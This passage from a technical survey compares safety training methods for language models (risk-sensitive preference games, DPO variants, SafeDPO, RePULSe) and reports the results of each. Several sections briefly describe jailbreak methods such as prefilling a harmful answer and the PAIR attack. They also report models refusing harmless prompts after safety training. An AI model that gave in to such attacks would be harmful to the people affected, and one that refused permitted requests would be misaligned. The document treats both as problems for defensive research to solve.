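Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) built such measures into preference training in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. In their risk-sensitive preference games, the model writes new answers during training, and a judge model estimates how likely each one is to beat the model's other answers to the same prompt. The ordinary game favors answers with a high average chance of winning. The risk-sensitive version replaces this average with CVaR or with entropic risk, a smoother measure that also emphasizes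 the worst results.

Suppose an answer has a 0.9 chance of beating each of six rivals but only a 0.2 chance against each of two others. Its average is 0.725, higher than that of an answer with a steady 0.7 chance against all eight. CVaR for the worst quarter averages only the two lowest chances, so the first answer scores 0.2 and the steady one 0.7, and training favors the steady one.

The "worst outcomes" in this method are therefore the rivals that an answer is least likely to beat. They need not be the most harmful answers or the rarest prompts. Severity affects the main experiment only through the data and the tests. Horwitz and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that records which of two answers is more helpful and how severe the harm in each is, on three levels. They tested the models on about 100 prompts of each kind against eight opponents.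 A model won only if the judge preferred its answer and a separate scoring model rated it safer.

The table gives the average win rate on the worst eighth of the prompts of each kind:

| Training | Random prompts | Helpfulness and safety conflict | Low severity | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one rival | 27.1 | 33.8 | 50.8 | 57.2 |
| Entropic risk, strong | 37.1 | 40.3 | 53.6 | 60.9 |
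| Entropic risk, weaker | 30.8 | 37.1 | 48.8 | 54.8 |
| CVaR, worst quarter of rivals | 36.8 | 37.2 | 49.4 | 56.5 |
| CVaR, worst eighth of rivals | 30.8 | 34.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 |

Strong entropic risk did best on every kind of prompt, but the other three versions did slightly worse than ordinary training on both low-severity and highest-severity prompts. The gains were larger on random prompts and on those where helpfulness and safety conflict. Horwitz and colleagues suggest that obvious harm gives a clearer training signal. This fits the high scores on severe prompts under every method, which indicate that severe cases can be easy to learn. Most of the differences are smaller than the reported spread of 5 to 12 points, and the worst eighth of 100 prompts is only about a dozen.

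The comparison also favors the risk-sensitive methods because they used eight rivals for each answer, while the ordinary method in the table used one. When ordinary training also used eight, the two approaches performed almost the same on random prompts. The risk-sensitive methods still had an advantage on the most severe prompts, which is better evidence that they help there.

Differences in sampling may confound even this comparison. The training description indicates that the methods differed in their sampler, among other things, and that the risk-sensitive runs used one that put at least four examples from each severity group in every batch of 64. Some of the advantage could therefore come from training on severe cases more regularly.

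### Does the average suffer?

Horwitz and colleagues say their method achieves "robustness without a performance tax". On random prompts, the entropic version raised the safety win rate by 1 to 3 points over ordinary training with eight rivals and did not lower the preference win rate. Its answers were also both preferred to and safer than the starting model's in 82.2% of comparisons.

This supports the claim for requests like those in the dataset. It doesn't rule out losses elsewhere, because all the test prompts came from the same safety data, and the judge was trained partly on that dataset's labels. A test restricted to safety prompts could miss a loss like the one in mathematics under Selective DPO.

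Two other versions in the study weight groups directly by severity, in the ratio 1:2:4:8 for safe, low, medium and high. If these weights apply to each group's average loss, as the description suggests, the high-severity group gets 53% of the total weight however few pairs it has. Both versions did better than ordinary training on severe prompts, but on random prompts they were a few points behind the risk-sensitive games against every opponent.

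Such a rule needs a severity label for every pair and enough severe examples to learn from. The sampler's minimum of four per batch changes little for a group with 5% of the data, which would average about three per batch without it. For a group with 0.1% of the data, the minimum would repeat each example about 62 times per pass, or more than 600 times in the study's ten passes. The model could easily memorize the wording of those examples.

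CVaR doesn't require labels, but it can't single out a very rare category either. If a developer applied it to prompts and averaged over the worst quarter, no prompt could get more than four times its usual weight. A category that made up 0.1% of prompts could then get at most 0.4% of the weight, even if the model failed on every prompt in it. Narrowing the tail would raise that limit but leave fewer examples to learn from. Horwitz and colleagues prove a guarantee for CVaR over rival answers in which halving the tail requires four times as much data. If the same rule held for prompts, narrowing the tail from 25% to 0.1% would require 62,500 times as much data.

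## Refusal training and clinical advice: when safety comparisons mislead

Training on safety pairs sometimes fails to make a model safer, and giving those pairs more weight then doesn't help. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests. Both models refused far less often after training, even though the refusal was the chosen response in every pair that contained one refusal and one harmful answer.

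The cause was likelihood displacement, in which the chosen responses became less probable even as the margins grew. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Displacement can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. Razin and colleagues used statements from the Persona dataset, which a model answers with one word of agreement or disagreement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then ran DPO on one random prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten such runs.

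| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, variants of No |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, variants of No |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | No, Never, Maybe, variants of Sure |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |

The harm came from the pair itself, since a single pair leaves no common comparisons to override it. The harm was worst when the two words in the pair meant nearly the same thing.

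A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next word by the inner product of this vector with the word's own vector. To widen the gap between the scores of a chosen and a rejected word, the gradient update moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. This changes every other word's score in proportion to the inner product of its vector with that difference.

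Suppose one coordinate measures how affirmative a word is, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is then +1, so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes the hidden embedding more affirmative. If the model starts with probabilities of 5% for "Yes", 85% for "No" and 10% for "Never", a step of size 2 along this coordinate changes them to 76%, 24% and 0.4%. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the model now usually answers "Yes". Real embeddings have thousands of coordinates, and training also changes the word vectors. Razin and colleagues prove that the same inner product still determines which words gain most.

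### Why extra weight makes it worse

The same reasoning applies to whole responses. Write g⁺ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g⁻ for that of the rejected one. A small step of plain gradient descent on a single pair has this effect:

change in log p(y⁺) ≈ step size × β σ(−m) × (⟨g⁺, g⁺⟩ − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩)

The chosen response loses probability whenever the bracket is negative, which happens when the rejected response's gradient points the same way as the chosen one's and is large enough. DPO's implicit weight σ(−m) and any factor a developer adds are both positive and multiply the bracket. When the bracket is negative, multiplying the pair's loss by ten therefore makes the chosen response's probability fall about ten times as fast.

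Razin and colleagues derived a score that estimates which pairs will do this, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Add up the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen response and call the sum P, then do the same for the rejected response and call it N. The score is

CHES = ⟨P, N⟩ − ⟨P, P⟩

which resembles the bracket with its sign reversed. A high score means that pushing the rejected response down will probably drag the chosen one down with it. Length affects the score, since nearly all the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive in practice. If the rejected response is twice as long and N = 2P, the score is ⟨P, P⟩. If it is half as long and N = P/2, the score is −½⟨P, P⟩. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalized version to filter data.

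They tested the original score by training models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in the ranking. Sets with higher scores always produced larger drops in the likelihood of the chosen responses, and on the lowest-scoring set that likelihood rose. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the two responses and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, barely predicted these changes. Other researchers also attribute displacement to similar responses, but *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that they measure similarity differently.

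### Refusals that taught models to comply

For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. If both answers had the same label, a general reward model chose the preferred one. The two models they trained were already fairly safe, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

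On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The data contained nothing that rewarded helpful answers to ordinary requests, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two harmful answers.

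Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores made the refusal rate rise instead of fall. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more than that made the rate fall again. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. Most of the low-scoring pairs contained one refusal and one harmful answer, so a developer with refusal labels could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only such pairs.

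Giving these pairs extra weight because their prompts were rare or severe, as in severity-weighted training, would have lowered the refusal rate faster. The training loss fell while the models became less safe, so it would not have revealed the problem. However, the experiment used only unsafe prompts and two fairly small models. In a general dataset, two-refusal pairs would be a small part of the data, and their effect could be weaker.

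*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a way to build pairs with more contrast. The chosen response is both safe and helpful, and the rejected response is the most harmful of the candidates.

With contrasting pairs, displacement can accompany too much caution rather than too little. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight model families on PKU-SafeRLHF. DPO made the models much harder to misuse, but they also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. The researchers tracked likelihoods on Gemma 2, where the chosen responses became much less probable. A falling likelihood therefore doesn't show whether a model is becoming too permissive or too cautious, so developers have to test for both.

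Suan adds a separate penalty that pulls the probability of each response back towards its reference value. Before scaling by a chosen multiplier, the pull on a response is at most half the maximum weight of the preference term, so it doesn't take over training. Cherednichenko and Klypa report that Suan came close to DPO's safety without the extra refusals. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) also changes the penalty for drifting from the reference. It proves that any such penalty must meet a certain condition to prevent displacement, though meeting it may not be enough.

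### Keeping up the pressure to refuse

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO suits refusal training poorly even when the pairs contrast well. DPO needs only a gap between the two responses, which it can create by making one particular harmful answer less probable. Suppose β is 0.5, as in the paper's experiments, and the harmful answer's log-probability falls by 10 while the refusal's stays the same. The margin is then 5, and the pair's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.007. DPO has almost stopped training on the pair, but the refusal is no more likely than before, and the model may give a different harmful answer instead. As with misranked pairs, the weight falls much less when β is small.

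Their method, DOOR, uses a separate loss for each response:

loss = −log p(refusal | prompt + start of the harmful answer) − (2/β) log σ(−β log(p(harmful)/p₀(harmful)))

The first part trains the model to imitate the refusal in the ordinary way, with a weight that is always 1, so its gradient fades only when the refusal is almost certain. The second part lowers the harmful answer's probability and fades once that probability is low enough. In the example above, DOOR would stop lowering the harmful answer's probability but keep raising the refusal's. DOOR also trains the model to refuse after a harmful answer has begun, because many attacks insert the first words of such an answer into the model's reply.

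A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that turn a reply into a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "However". At every token, it compares the probability under a safety-trained model with the probability under the reference model. A token that is four times as probable under the safety-trained model gets a weight of 4, or 2 with a milder setting. To preserve general ability, both versions also train on ordinary instructions, which get 80% of the total weight.

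Zhao, Cai and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B for ten passes and then started the models' replies with 3 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. This attack rarely succeeded at any length against models trained with DOOR or W-DOOR. The test closely resembles the training data, so the gains they report against multi-turn attacks and attacks with added nonsense text are better evidence that the methods generalize.

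### Balanced DPO

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's single loss but change the balance between the two responses. They measure how well a model "comprehends" a response by the mutual information I between prompt and response, estimated as the drop in the model's average uncertainty per token once it sees the prompt. The response with the higher value gets less weight:

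λ⁺ = 2(I⁻)^α / ((I⁺)^α + (I⁻)^α), λ⁻ = 2(I⁺)^α / ((I⁺)^α + (I⁻)^α)

At the recommended α = 1.5, a chosen response with twice the mutual information of the rejected one gets a weight of 0.52, and the rejected one gets 1.48. A scaling factor then restores the pair's overall weight to DPO's usual σ(−m), so the method changes only the balance within each pair.

Three 7-billion-parameter models were trained on 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half of which had unsafe prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered safely.

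| Test | Model | Before | DPO | SafeDPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | Qwen2 | 80.5 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 92.0 |
| | Mistral | 47.1 | 70.3 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| | Vicuna | 67.5 | 78.9 | 80.5 | 85.6 |
| PAIR attack | Qwen2 | 58 | 76 | 68 | 80 |
| | Mistral | 32 | 72 | 78 | 80 |
| | Vicuna | 44 | 56 | 52 | 58 |

Unlike in the refusal experiment, plain DPO made all three models safer on both tests, likely because every training pair with an unsafe prompt contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one.

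Balanced DPO did best throughout, though some leads are tiny. The PAIR test has only 50 prompts, so a two-point lead is one prompt. None of the safety tests counted refusals of harmless requests, so part of the gain could be extra caution. The reason for the gain is also uncertain. On unsafe prompts, the models usually had more mutual information with the safe response, so Balanced DPO weakens the pull towards the refusal and strengthens the push away from the harmful answer. DOOR does the reverse, yet both methods reportedly improve safety.

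Testing the method's parts separately adds to the doubt. On StrongReject, Qwen2 scored 84.0% with DPO, 85.3% with the balancing weights alone, 86.6% with the scaling factor alone and 92.0% with both. But if the two responses have equal weights, the scaling factor is always 1 and the method is identical to DPO. Either the version with the factor alone still used the balancing weights to compute it, or its 2.6-point gain over DPO is ordinary variation between runs. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 DPO variants in which none beat plain DPO after a correction for multiple tests.

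Zhao, Wang and colleagues also split their data at the median gap in mutual information and trained on each half with plain DPO, without the new loss. The half with larger gaps produced larger margins but less safe models. For Mistral, the difference was 1.3 points on StrongReject and 4 points on XSTest's unsafe prompts.

### Coverage against quantity

If contrast matters so much, a developer may need far fewer safety pairs than the usual datasets contain. In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) pooled 259,000 pairs from five safety datasets and kept 30,000 (11.6%). Their selection rule needs no trial training run or judge model.

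The method represents each pair by a difference vector, the average hidden embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. It uses the main directions of variation in the largest dataset as shared axes and adds axes for directions that appear only in one of the smaller datasets. Each pair's feature vector measures how strongly its difference vector points along each axis. The pair's strength, q, is the length of this feature vector.

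Pairs then enter the selection one at a time, mostly according to how much they increase the determinant of a similarity matrix. For two pairs with similarity K, which is 1 for identical features and near 0 for very different ones, the determinant is

q₁² q₂² (1 − K²)

Suppose the first pair has strength 1. Adding a second pair of strength 1 in an entirely new direction gives a determinant of 1. Adding a pair that is twice as strong but has a similarity of 0.9 to the first gives a determinant of 0.76, so the rule selects the weaker pair in the new direction.

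Robustness in the table is 100 minus the average success rate across four attacks or sets of harmful prompts. Utility is the average score on a test of truthfulness and a test of recognizing toxic text.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.2 3B: robustness | Utility | Gemma 3 1B: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| 10,000 at random | 81.0 | 53.8 | 67.9 |
| 30,000 at random | 81.1 | 54.1 | 69.2 |
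| 10,000 by strength only | 90.8 | 55.7 | 72.7 |
| 10,000 by DOG-DPO | 95.6 | 55.8 | 76.5 |
| 30,000 by strength only | 96.1 | 57.2 | 76.9 |
| 30,000 by DOG-DPO | 96.6 | 57.6 | 77.3 |
| All 259,000 | 97.7 | 60.3 | 74.4 |

For Llama, the selected 30,000 pairs gave 95% of the robustness gained from the full data, while a random 30,000 gave 28%. Increasing the random sample from 10,000 to 30,000 made almost no difference. The selected pairs gave about two thirds of the full data's utility gain.

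Coverage mattered most when the budget was small. The diversity rule beat selection by strength alone by 4 to 5 points with 10,000 pairs, but by only about half a point with 30,000. Strength alone therefore explains much of the benefit. A strong pair is one whose two responses differ clearly in the model's own representation, so this result agrees with the refusal experiment, where pairs of nearly identical responses caused the harm.

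However, the rule isn't designed to protect rare comparisons. On the dataset-specific axes, it reduces the features of pairs that are unusual for their dataset, on the assumption that they are noise. It would do the same to pairs about an unusual kind of emergency. The rule also squares the features, which makes a pair almost identical to the same pair with its label reversed, so it can find new directions but can't detect whether a label points the right way along them.

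Robustness scores also don't measure excessive caution. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with Selective DPO, which discards difficult pairs. The model blocked every attack in three of the four tests but refused 39% of harmless prompts in one dataset.

### When experts prefer an answer that is no safer

All these methods assume that the chosen response is the safer one. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, checked this assumption for medical advice. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model wrote each one, and made 26,804 choices in all. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. In 5,168 comparisons, the same clinician chose between the two answers and scored both.

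| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Equal | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

In 19.8% of comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of these criteria. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but the table supports a milder conclusion. When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians preferred the more harmless answer 93% of the time, and many of the ties may be between two harmless answers. But clinicians may score an answer generously because they have just chosen it, which would hide some contradictions between preference and safety.

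Appearance clearly affected the choices. A statistical model that used length, clarity and completeness fit them slightly better than one that used accuracy and harmlessness (fit scores of 0.588 and 0.551). But completeness isn't purely a matter of style, because clinicians rated it themselves and could mark an answer incomplete for leaving out a vital warning.

Results also differed widely between fields, which the overall rankings did not show. Clinicians found a harmful or inaccurate element in 89.9% of answers about electrocardiograms, which required reading an image, but in only 0.5% of answers about endocrinology. The most preferred model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings and the second most preferred in 7.2%, although the models did not all answer the same cases.

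Elhassan and colleagues evaluated models and didn't train any. But if a developer used these choices as preference pairs, 42% would teach a model nothing about harmlessness and 4% would teach it the wrong thing, however heavily they were weighted. The researchers reversed a choice whenever the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, which changed the models' ranking considerably.

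### Relabeling instead of reweighting

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, apply a similar correction to training data. Their method needs a label for each response that marks it as safe or unsafe, and follows three rules:

- If the chosen response is safe, keep the pair.
- If the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, drop the pair.

The rules follow from treating an unsafe response as infinitely bad. Any safe response is then better than any unsafe one, however helpful the unsafe one is. The best possible model never gives an unsafe response, so ranking two unsafe responses is pointless.

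*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward that subtracts a penalty C for every unsafe response. Suppose an unsafe answer is more helpful by 3 points, so that 95% of raters prefer it. A penalty of 10 puts the safe answer ahead by 7. But building this penalty into the loss doesn't reverse a pair that a rater has already labeled, as a swap would. The loss on a pair with an unsafe winner becomes −log σ(m + 10), whose weight at m = 0 is σ(−10), or 0.00005. The pair then hardly affects training, and the little effect it has still favors the unsafe answer.

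If many raters judged each pair, the 5% who preferred the safe answer would correct this, because their choices would have a weight near 1. Most datasets record only one choice per pair, so someone has to swap the label. Very large penalties also make the loss numerically unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues swap and drop pairs by the same rules as SafeDPO and then use a more moderate penalty.

Kim, Kim and colleagues tested the alternatives on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The results below come from XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

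| Training | Safe answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose winner is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Removing the pairs with unsafe winners, which gives them a weight of zero, helped only a little. Swapping the winner and loser instead trains the model against the unsafe response. SafeDPO also adds a margin that makes the model separate safe and unsafe responses further, but the swap accounts for most of the safety gain. With the margin set to zero, the model was still very safe, and adding the margin to ordinary DPO without swapping labels didn't make it comparably safe.

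SafeDPO probably reduces helpfulness more than the automatic scores indicate. A scoring model rated it about as helpful as other safety methods, but when five people rated answers to 100 questions, its helpfulness score was 0.50, compared with 0.87 for the model before preference training. Its safety score rose from 0.43 to 0.94. Many of the questions were unsafe, so some of the lost helpfulness was help the model should not have given.

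Once the labels are right, extra weight can help a little. Nguyen and colleagues increased the weight of pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser beyond what DPO's logistic loss allows, using a constant λ to control the increase. If such a pair is 2 short of its target margin, it has 1.8 times the weight of an ordinary new pair under that loss, 5.8 times with λ = 0.2 and 12 times with λ = 0.6. On a model with half a billion parameters, λ = 0.2 gave the best combination of safety and helpfulness, and both fell sharply at 0.6 and above.

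Relabeling still depends on which differences the safety labels can record. With yes-or-no labels, both answers to the medicine question with a hint of self-harm would probably count as safe, and the rater's choice would stay the same. The rule that drops pairs with two unsafe answers also removes the most data where the model most often answers unsafely. If 80% of its answers to some rare kind of request are unsafe, the rule drops 64% of randomly sampled pairs. To train on those requests, a developer would have to add a safe answer from another source.

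## Failures too rare to be sampled, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A preference pair can include an answer that the model would almost never write. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers instead. For each prompt, it writes a small group of answers, a reward model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. If the model never writes a particular harmful answer during training, no update directly makes that answer less probable, however harmful it is.

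Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt once in 10,000 tries. A group of eight answers contains it with probability 1 − 0.9999⁸, or about 0.08%, so the training program would have to draw, on average, about 1,250 groups of answers to that prompt to get one that contains it.

The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, moves the parameters in the direction

average over the sampled answers of (r(y) − b) × ∇log p(y)

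where b is a baseline, often the average reward of the other answers in the group. The factor r(y) − b plays the role of DPO's implicit weight. A developer can make it a hundred times larger for dangerous answers, but this changes nothing in the 99.92% of groups that contain none.

Training also slows down as failures become rarer. In a simple case, a model can give only a good answer or a bad one, and each has its own adjustable score. If the bad answer has probability p, the average update to the gap between the scores is proportional to p(1 − p), and the time needed to halve p is roughly proportional to 1/p. Halving p from 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 100 times as long as halving it from 1 in 100. In DPO, a pair of the same two answers would start with a weight of one half, however small p was.

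Real models do somewhat better than this, because an update against one bad answer also makes similar ones less probable. It is uncertain how much such updates reduce the probability of an unusual kind of failure.

### Prompts whose answers all earn the same reward

Reinforcement learning can also learn nothing from a prompt when the model fails every time. If all eight answers to a medicine question miss a hint of self-harm and each get a reward of 0.2, every reward equals the average of the others, so r(y) − b is zero for every answer and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

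Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version of this. For rewards between −1 and 1,

length of a prompt's average gradient ≤ 6 × L × J × s^(2/3)

L is the number of tokens in an answer, J measures how much the model's outputs change with its parameters, and s is the standard deviation of the rewards for the model's answers to this prompt. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so a prompt with uniformly bad answers gets as little training as one with uniformly good answers.

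If a good answer earns 1 and a bad one −1, s is 1 when both are equally likely and 0.02 when one has a probability of 1 in 10,000. This lowers the limit by a factor of about 14. The gradient itself can fall much further, and in the two-answer model above it falls by a factor of 2,500. Optimizers such as Adam don't fix this, because they rescale the update for the whole batch and the neglected prompts remain a negligible part of it.

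Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5. Three of the seven datasets had many prompts on which the model's answers all earned about the same mediocre reward. Reinforcement learning barely improved the answers to these prompts, and supervised fine-tuning did better. Raising the learning rate, adjusting the sampling temperature and rewarding more varied output did not solve the problem.

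A short phase of supervised fine-tuning beforehand worked best, since it teaches the model to write some good answers, which reinforcement learning can then favor. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. A developer worried about rare cases should not pick that 1% at random, because a random 1% has about an even chance of including no prompts from a category of 61.

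### A second model that looks for bad answers

If the main model rarely writes the answers that training should suppress, another model can write them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, built a method called RePULSe on this idea. The second model learns to imitate a target distribution that favors low rewards:

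t(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(−k·r(y))

Here p(y) is the main model's current probability for the answer, and k sets how strongly the target favors bad answers. Suppose a dangerous answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward 5 points below all the others. With k = 2, the exponential factor multiplies its odds by about 22,000, which raises its probability to 69% under the target. Because the formula includes p(y), the target concentrates on bad answers that the main model might still give.

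For each prompt, a training step goes as follows:

1. The second model writes several answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The program updates the second model to match the target more closely.
3. It gives each of these answers an importance weight, t(y) divided by the second model's probability for it, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
4. The main model writes its own group of answers.
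5. The main model's update combines ordinary REINFORCE on its own answers with a term that lowers the log-probability of the second model's answers, in proportion to their importance weights.

A multiplier sets the strength of the extra term. Values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best, and higher values lowered the quality of the average answer too much. Zhao and colleagues train the second model with a loss that penalizes missing any part of the target, because a model that had found only one kind of bad answer would leave the others untouched.

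They first tried a different extra term, which applied REINFORCE to the second model's answers with their average reward as the baseline. Nearly all of these answers were bad, so the update raised the probability of the least bad ones, and the main model soon learned to write poor answers. Preference pairs with two unsafe answers carry the same risk, which is one reason to drop them, as SafeDPO does.

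The comparison methods were REINFORCE, the more elaborate algorithm PPO, and REINFORCE with a transformed reward that penalizes low scores exponentially. A fourth method kept RePULSe's extra term but took its samples from the main model, to test whether the second model is necessary. Because RePULSe needs two sets of answers per step, and so about twice the computation, the other methods got twice as many updates.

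Zhao and colleagues first ran an experiment small enough that they could calculate the failure rate exactly. The small model DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, a toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and any completion containing a word from a list of mostly swear words counted as bad. REINFORCE and PPO quickly made bad completions less probable but then made little further progress, much as the two-answer calculation predicts. RePULSe kept lowering their probability and ended far below the other two methods, with almost the same average reward. High reward didn't mean good text, because nothing penalized the main model for drifting away from normal language, and late in training it typically wrote "member member".

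Two larger experiments added such a penalty. They used SmolLM with 135 million parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, trained on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary. An answer counted as bad if its reward fell below a strict threshold, which for SmolLM was −5 on a scale where most answers scored between −5 and 5. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between the average result and the share of bad answers, and for SmolLM the improvement came where bad answers were already rare. The trade-off remained because, with a penalty for drift, the model that maximizes the average objective still gives some bad answers, and reducing them further must lower that objective.

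RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack with optimized nonsense text. The test used only ten prompts, but an attack counted as successful if even one of 1,000 answers was bad, which is a sensible standard for rare failures.

These results depend on training the models almost to convergence. When Zhao and colleagues weakened the penalty for drift, which made training converge more slowly, RePULSe did far worse after two passes through the data than the other methods did after four. If a model gives very few bad answers at the start, the second model may also have too little to learn from, which is a problem for the failures that are hardest to sample. The second model is also deliberately harmful, so a capable one would be dangerous if someone stole or released it.

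RePULSe also searches for rare answers, not rare prompts. If no training prompt contains a faint hint of self-harm, the second model can't search for bad answers to such prompts. RePULSe also used the same reward model for training and for deciding which answers were bad. An answer that misses the hint but reads well could get an ordinary score, and then RePULSe would neither suppress it nor count it as a failure.

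### Learning only from the worst samples

Risk-averse fine-tuning needs fewer resources. It trains on the model's own answers, eventually using only the worst of them, to raise the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst part of the results. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model already fine-tuned on good examples. It trains on whole batches at first, so that the model continues to learn from successful answers, then gradually drops the highest-scoring ones. With batches of 100 answers and a target of 40%, the updates would eventually use only the 40 lowest-scoring answers.

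They tested this mainly on GPT-2, which had to continue texts in a positive or non-toxic way. On film reviews that began very negatively, the average sentiment score was −2.47 after supervised fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. Scores also improved on two toxicity tasks, but the model became slightly worse at predicting real positive reviews, with perplexity rising from 44.3 to 47.4.

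The better scores don't always mean better writing. For example, one prompt is an angry review that stops just after calling the film awful and the plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continues it by writing that the acting "was fantastic".

The method mostly shifts training towards prompts that tend to produce bad answers. It does little to correct a bad answer that almost never occurs, because a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a batch of 100 answers.

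A developer also has to choose how large a tail to train on. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, let developers change this size after training. Their model takes the size of the tail as an extra input, which training varies at random between the worst 10% and the worst 90% of answers. A small network predicts the score at which the chosen tail begins. An answer below that threshold gets a penalty equal to its shortfall divided by the size of the tail, so the penalty is ten times the shortfall when the tail is the worst 10%. Answers above the threshold all count the same. Making the size adjustable adds about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time.

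The table gives average scores over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers for Pythia with 70 million parameters. The adjustable model had not trained on either setting. Higher scores are better.

| Model trained on | Harmlessness: worst 20% | Worst 80% | Positive reviews: worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst 10% only | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| The worst 90% only | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
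| The same tail as in the test (a separate model for each) | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Adjustable tail | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model performs nearly as well as a separate model for each setting. Being adjustable seems useful on film reviews, though the scores vary a lot between runs. It adds little on harmlessness, because the model trained on the worst 10% does almost as well as any other even when the test covers the worst 80%. But the harmlessness score doesn't measure helpfulness, so it might not reflect the main drawback of being too cautious.

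### Can the reward model recognize a rare failure?

All these methods rely on the reward model to give a rare failure a low score. It might not do so, because, as Liu (2025) hypothesizes in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, reward models develop distinct groups of neurons, or circuits, for rare kinds of comparison. Under this hypothesis, few training examples reach these circuits, so their scores are unreliable, and a language model in training can drift towards inputs that they score too highly.

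The proposed remedy is to find neurons that are much more or less active on rare comparisons than on common ones, then change their activity to check whether they affect the score. Developers would then generate extra training examples that activate the least reliable circuits. The proposal also gives an upper limit on the error for rare inputs. Part of this limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rare examples, so halving that part would take four times as many examples.

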